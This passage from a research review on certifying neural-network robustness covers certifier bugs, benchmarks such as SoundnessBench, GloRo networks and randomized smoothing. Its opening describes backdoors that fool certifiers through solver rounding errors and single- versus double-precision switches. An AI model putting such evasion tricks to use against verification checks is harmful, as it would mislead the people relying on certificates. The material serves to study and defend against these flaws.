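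Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network to deceive a certifier. The network has a hidden backdoor that exploits numerical errors in the certifier's optimisation solver. Szász and colleagues tested it on several certifiers and found that MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly missed the backdoor, while five configurations that rely on bound propagation detected it. MN-BaB's certificates, on which the *CTBENCH* results rely, therefore cannot be trusted when the network comes from a malicious supplier.

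Szász and colleagues also built backdoors that exploit the mismatch between the certified and the deployed network. A neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ outputs 0 in single precision and 1 in double, and this difference can switch other behaviour on or off. One of their MNIST networks had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Each of the ten certifier configurations they tested missed a backdoor set for the precision it did not use. All ten also missed a backdoor triggered by certain orders of addition, although that one did not activate in any of the eight environments where they ran the network.

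Researchers who train their own networks by gradient descent have no reason to insert such neurons. The evidence suggests that F due to rounding is very small in their results, although Murray tested this directly on only one certifier, which is rather conservative. An exact certifier is not conservative, so it could accept an input with a margin of a millionth.

### Programming errors

Programming errors in a certifier can affect its results on ordinary networks and are hard to notice. Many certifiers run an attack first, so test cases with easily found adversarial examples never reach the code that computes the bounds. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept 206 cases in which neither PGD, with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts, nor a further set of strong attacks could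 find an adversarial example. Each case still contains a known misclassified point, so any certificate for it is false.

α,β-CROWN issued 10 false certificates with its usual method of splitting neurons, and the 2023 version of another certifier, Marabou, issued 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued none. All of α,β-CROWN's errors occurred on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean. The code wrongly treated the window as always moving by its own width. NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both tools compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. The library's developers corrected the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The exact cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown.

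When the correct answers are unknown, a false result can look like a success. Zhou and colleagues recall that Marabou appeared to certify every case in one benchmark at the 2023 verification competition, but the organisers later found these results unsound. Troxell and colleagues discovered another error when they set ε just above a network's exact robust radius. A popular certifier mishandled "or" conditions and declared non-robust cases robust. Robustness checks commonly use such conditions because a prediction is wrong if any other class scores higher than the correct one. The developers have since corrected this error also.

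The competition has adopted tests of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version of SoundnessBench in which every case had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably meant a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 cases on the main track with one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results and nnenum had 58. Five of the 13 tools had none. These counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. They may also omit some borderline false certificates, because the organisers did not penalise a proof if the only counterexample relied on a numerical tolerance.

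### Whether training could exploit an error

A sound certifier's bound can't exceed the true margin, which limits how much training can lower the loss by tightening the bound. A faulty certifier can return a bound above the true margin, and training can then lower the loss further by pushing the bound even further above it.

An error can also leave part of the network unchecked. If the IBP code omits the second ReLU unit in the earlier network, which has margin 1.5 − ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], it returns 0.5 for every c, although the true worst-case margin at c = 3 is −1.5. The verified loss then no longer penalizes a large c, so training may increase c if that improves ordinary accuracy on other images. An evaluator using the same code would certify the result, but a separately written certifier would not.

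Gradient descent is less likely to exploit rounding, because the usual gradient calculation treats the arithmetic as exact and so doesn't show which changes to the weights would increase rounding errors. Tuning could still exploit either kind of error. A developer who picks the network with the highest certified accuracy from several hundred will tend to favour networks with more false certificates.

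Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) provide the closest evidence in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They examined the code for an existing training method that estimates Lipschitz constants for its training loss and uses them again for certification. The certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*), so an estimate that is too small makes a network look too robust. The code used power iteration, which approaches the relevant value from below and so can underestimate it. A separate bug made the estimate far too small for networks with very small weights.

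Tobler and colleagues exploited the bug by training an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next. This leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged, but the code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images in the 10,000-image test set. Even if these included every image the network misclassified, the reported figure was at least 85 points too high.

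Tobler and colleagues did not obtain this figure through certified training, but they report that an adversary who chooses the initial weights can mislead the certifier even after robust training. So training on the faulty estimate does not necessarily remove the problem. No published experiment appears to show gradient descent finding such an error from ordinary starting weights, either with this method or with IBP-based training, but it remains possible.

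### Which checks help

Pooling certifiers, which is safe when all of them are sound, also pools their errors. If Fᵢ is the set of inputs that certifier i falsely certifies, the pool's false certificates are

F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₜ

Five certifiers that each wrongly accept a different 0.1% of the images would together wrongly accept 0.5%. Running a strong certifier last does not correct these errors, because it is run only on the inputs that the faster ones did not accept.

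A more cautious evaluator can count only inputs that two separately written certifiers both prove robust. This lowers certified accuracy only slightly when both certifiers are strong. For the *CTBENCH* network on which MN-BaB and OVAL nearly always agreed, it would fall from 64.41% to 64.36%. But agreement offers less protection when the certifiers share code. Requiring both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to agree would not have removed all the false certificates caused by auto_LiRPA, which both use. Writing another certifier has become easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool, and it came second in the 2026 competition with no incorrect results.

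Attacking certified inputs can prove that a certifier is faulty, but SoundnessBench shows that even strong attacks can miss errors. Evaluators usually attack first and exclude any input the attack breaks from the certified total, but this also discards useful tests. An evaluator can run the certifier on those inputs with its own attack switched off, and any certificate it issues must be false. For the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* at ε = 2/255, this would provide 1,113 test cases, not counting images misclassified without any perturbation. Many would be easy, because a slightly faulty certifier can still reject an input whose margin is clearly negative.

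Sound rounding prevents errors in the certifier's arithmetic by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the first numerical example, it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 up to 2²⁴ + 2. The bracket is then at most 2 and the bound on the margin is −1.5, so the certifier correctly does not issue a certificate. Sound rounding also makes the bound looser. Murray compared two certifiers that also account for rounding in the network. GPUPoly, an existing tool, certified almost nothing on four of five image networks in single precision. Murray's own certifier lost little certified accuracy except on the CIFAR-10 network, and it rejected every false certificate found in the earlier experiments.

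Rounding outwards is not enough if the deployed network adds numbers in an unknown order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed in one order can miss results that another order produces. Jia and Rinard point out that certifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999 does not give a guarantee either. They recommend stating which implementations a certificate covers, or restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid so that rounding can remove any differences between implementations.

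Checkable proofs protect against programming errors in the certifier. The certifier records the steps of its argument and a separate, simpler program checks them, so users need to trust only the checker. Zhou and colleagues note that existing versions work only with particular certifiers, and the organisers of the 2026 competition describe mandatory proofs of robustness as a long-term goal. Tobler and colleagues instead proved their certifier's code correct with a program verifier and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. This certifier still produced Murray's false certificates, because its correctness proof assumes that the network also computes exactly.

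## The case for judging a method with its own certifier

Some systems would have to issue certificates while they run. The certifier is then part of the product, so the relevant figure is the certified accuracy of the network and certifier together. Cross-certifier evaluation instead treats the certifier as a measuring instrument that an evaluator can replace with a better one.

### The network and its certifier as one product

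*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system. It returns the network's prediction if the certifier proves that prediction robust at the input received, and otherwise gives no answer. Suppose an attacker moves a clean input by at most ε. If the certifier proves the prediction robust at the new point, the proof also covers the clean input, so the network assigns both inputs to the same class.

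The share of unperturbed inputs that this system answers correctly is its certified accuracy under its own certifier and time limit. Robustness that the certifier can't prove in time has no value here. A network with 70% true robust accuracy and 20% certified accuracy gives fewer correct answers than one with 55% and 54%.

Mangal and colleagues go further and argue that certification is useful mainly in combination with certified training. Fast certifiers are loose on networks trained without regard to them, and complete certifiers are too slow. Mangal and colleagues cite 2021 results in which leading certifiers needed up to five minutes per input to settle at most 80% of cases on a small adversarially trained network. Certified training can make a fast, loose certifier tight on one particular network, which biases comparisons but is what the developer of a run-time system wants.

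Kaulen and colleagues made a similar recommendation in 2026, to limit the compute that research requires. In their experiments, long time limits had rarely changed which networks came out best, and they worried that only groups with large computing clusters could run such long evaluations. They want developers of IBP-based methods to aim for networks that take little compute to certify, instead of raising time limits to certify a few more inputs.

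Even a sound run-time certificate does not show that the prediction is correct or that nobody has attacked the input, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. If the network misclassifies the clean input, the certificate protects a wrong answer. If an attacker moved the input by more than ε, the system may certify the attacker's class.

An attacker can also stop the system from answering by moving an input to a point where the certifier fails. The certifier checks robustness within ε of the input it receives, so the network must be robust within 2ε of the clean input to guarantee an answer after an attack of size ε. Certified accuracy at ε therefore measures how often the system answers correctly when nobody is attacking it.

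### Two time limits, two choices

Suppose two users choose among the six CIFAR-10 networks that Mao and colleagues trained for ε = 2/255. The first allows one second per image, which is enough for IBP and CROWN-IBP but often not for branch and bound. This user should choose the network trained with CROWN-IBP, because CROWN-IBP certifies 54.86% of images on it, against 23.31% on the MTL-IBP network. The second allows 1,000 seconds per image and can also run MN-BaB. This user should choose the MTL-IBP network, which reaches 64.41% certified accuracy, against 57.11% for the CROWN-IBP network.

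The one-second figures are minimums, because MN-BaB would certify some images within the first second and Mao and colleagues do not report how many. The first user's choice also depends on what the system does with uncertified predictions. If it passes them on with a warning, the user gets the correct class for 78.82% of unperturbed images with the MTL-IBP network and 67.60% with the CROWN-IBP network, though far more of the CROWN-IBP network's predictions are certified.

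A third user needs predictions within a millisecond and wants them to resist attacks, but doesn't need certificates at run time. This user can certify the networks once, before deployment, with the slowest certifier available. As their intervals showed, the MTL-IBP network is certainly more robust than the CROWN-IBP one, so this user should choose it regardless of the time limit on predictions.

The product argument therefore justifies reporting the certified accuracy of a network paired with a fast certifier, as long as the running time is reported too. It does not justify concluding that the training method produces more robust networks, because the one-second user correctly prefers one of the two least robust networks of the six. Even comparing products needs care, since a developer aiming for one second would have tuned MTL-IBP differently.

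### Lipschitz-constrained networks

For some methods, the certificate is built into the network. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, introduce GloRo Nets, which have one extra output for "not certified". Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on how fast the score of class i can change per unit of Euclidean distance, anywhere in the input space. If the network predicts class j, the extra output is

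y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) ε ]

If yⱼ exceeds the extra output y⊥, no class can overtake j within ε, even if the strongest rival's score rises and class j's falls as fast as the bounds allow. In training, the extra output counts as a class that is never correct, so an ordinary classification loss penalises failed certificates along with errors.

The bound Kᵢ is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. A developer can compute it once after training, so each certificate then takes almost no extra computation. GloRo training also makes the bound far tighter. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was above ten million. For the GloRo network it was 15.8, and Leino and colleagues found a lower bound of 11.0, so the upper bound is at most 1.44 times the true constant.

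The certificate depends on more than the network's predictions. Take one input x, and let a classifier predict the first class when its score is positive and the second when it is negative. Compare two scores:

g(x) = x everywhere

f(x) = x up to x = 1, and 10x − 9 beyond it

f and g have the same sign at every x, so they make identical predictions and are equally robust. At x = 0.5 with ε = 0.4, the certificate requires the score to exceed K × 0.4. For g, K is 1 and the score of 0.5 exceeds 0.4, so the check succeeds. For f, K is 10 because of the steep part, and the score of 0.5 is below 4, so the check fails. A comparison based on this certificate would favour g even though f is equally robust.

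*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that, for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some function like g has the same boundary and can be certified exactly by this check. Mangal and colleagues draw on this result to argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict, as long as inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart. They concede that training may not find such a function and that piecewise-linear networks need extra capacity to approximate it.

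Leino and colleagues compared GloRo with two earlier deterministic methods: KW, which trains on an LP-based bound, and BCP, which uses local Lipschitz bounds. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 36/255, and the time taken to certify the whole test set.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Certification time (seconds) |
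|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 0.4 |
| KW | 60.1 | 56.2 | 50.9 | 2,515.6 |
| BCP | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 5.8 |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1 | not given | 64.2 | 36,845.5 |

As a product with deterministic guarantees, GloRo is clearly the best of the three, because it certifies the most images in the least time. It is also more robust than KW, since its certified accuracy exceeds KW's attack accuracy. The comparison with BCP is less clear. GloRo leads by 7.1 points in certified accuracy, but its true lead could be anywhere from −2.4 to 17.9 points. (These limits assume that each row describes a single network, although some of the KW and BCP figures come from earlier papers.)

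A tighter certifier could narrow that range, but no published study appears to have re-certified GloRo networks with a method from another family. The closest work, by Tobler and colleagues, replaces GloRo's Lipschitz estimates with sound bounds, but its certifier still compares the lead with a global constant, so it would share most of the looseness. One practical obstacle is the MinMax activation function, with which GloRo networks work best. The KW and BCP certifiers would need substantial changes to support it.

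### Randomized smoothing

With randomized smoothing, the certificate is even harder to separate from the network. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and the smoothed classifier predicts the class that a base classifier gives most often under that noise. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and a proof that the base classifier is robust would not carry over to it.

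If the most likely class has probability p_A above ½, the smoothed prediction stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network. As Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, explain, the usual procedure runs the base classifier on N noisy copies of the input and derives a lower limit for p_A. The standard settings are N = 100,000 and a failure probability of 0.001. Over 10,000 images, the limit may therefore be too high for about ten of them, and the certificates are sound only in a statistical sense.

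Developers usually train the base classifier on images with the same noise. This corresponds to training against a certifier's bound, because R depends only on how the base classifier performs on noisy copies. But an evaluator can't test for bias by certifying with a different σ, because that changes the smoothed classifier.

The noise level σ also caps the certified radius R. Even if the base classifier is right on all 100,000 copies, R is only about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the cap is 0.95, so certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is zero for every network, however robust.

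Smoothing certificates can be loose, too. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives one class with probability 0.75 at every input. Its smoothed prediction never changes, so its true radius is unlimited, but the formula gives a radius of only 0.67σ.

Some of the looseness comes from an avoidable choice of formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the formula above with one that also uses the probability p_B of the second most likely class:

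R′ = ½ σ [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

R′ is never smaller than R. For example, with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, the formula for R gives no certificate, while the formula for R′ gives a radius of 0.36σ.

On full-size ImageNet photographs, a shared certificate reduced one new method's lead over plain smoothing from 5.9 points to 0.9. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) introduces the method, which masks irrelevant parts of each image so that the rest needs less noise. At σ = 1, its ordinary accuracy was 53.8%, against 47.9% for plain smoothing. Under the simpler formula, certified accuracy at a radius of zero was 44.5% for the new method and 43.6% for plain smoothing. A radius of zero allows no perturbation, so true robust accuracy there equals ordinary accuracy, and the certification gaps are 9.3 and 4.3 points.

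### Average certified radius

Many smoothing papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, the mean of R over the test set, with R counted as zero for misclassified inputs. Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using this metric. They compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes and σ = 1. The first always predicts the same class, so it is right on half the inputs, with p_A = 1, and wrong on the rest. The second is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9.

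| Noisy copies per input (N) | Always the same class | Right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice as the certification budget grows, although neither classifier changes. Beyond 200 copies, the useless classifier stays ahead. At 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9, while the other's can never exceed 1.28. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius of 1 would rank them sensibly at that budget, giving the useless classifier 50% and the other 100%.

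This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. Inputs with p_A below 0.5 add nothing to the average, and raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

To test whether this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues designed a training method to exploit it. They discarded hard images during training, sampled easy ones more often, and searched for noise that still fooled the base classifier on the easy images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this raised the average certified radius from 0.562 for plain Gaussian training to 0.760, slightly above the best earlier method. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, so the method does improve robustness at large radii, and Sun and colleagues accept that earlier methods made real progress there too. But certified accuracy at radius zero fell from 68.7% to 59.3%, a loss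 on hard images that the average radius doesn't show.

The average certified radius has been influential. Sun and colleagues surveyed leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten papers that customised the base model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of them relied on this metric without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

For a fixed budget, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. When budgets differ, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A, estimated with a large N. If one classifier has at least as many inputs with p_A above every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it does at least as well under any budget. This comparison no longer depends on N, but it still measures smoothing certificates rather than true robustness.

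### Smoothing against deterministic training

Mao and colleagues made what they call a preliminary comparison between their *CTBENCH* networks and adaptive smoothing on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, the best smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 51.98%, against 64.41% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the figures were 14.57% and 35.41%.

Part of the difference comes from the shape of the perturbation set. Plain smoothing certifies a Euclidean distance, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 55ε. Covering ε = 8/255 therefore takes a radius of 1.74, which requires heavy noise that lowers accuracy. Masking reduces this problem, but *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* reports only modest gains on plain CIFAR-10 images, which contain little irrelevant background. Its gains were larger on images with distracting surroundings, which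 *CTBENCH* does not include.

The two sets of figures also come from different experimental setups. The smoothing experiments used another architecture and, in the main results, only 200 test images. Those images happened to be hard ones, with ordinary accuracy at σ = 0.5 of 64.0%, compared with 67.9% on all 10,000. The smoothing experiments also allowed a failure probability of 0.05 per image, which favours smoothing. With 200 images, the sampling error on a figure near 52% is about 3.5 points, so MTL-IBP's 12-point lead at 2/255 probably reflects a real difference in certified accuracy.

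It is not known whether MTL-IBP is also more robust. Mao and colleagues give no attack accuracy for the smoothed classifiers, so the only upper limit on their robust accuracy is their ordinary accuracy, which is 65.47% for the best one at 2/255. The interval for its robust accuracy, from 51.98% to 65.47%, overlaps the MTL-IBP interval of 64.41% to 67.69%. A strong attack on the smoothed classifier could settle which is more robust. Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons among smoothing methods are often unfair as well, because papers differ in architecture, tuning and noise distribution. They propose a benchmark like *CTBENCH* for that field.
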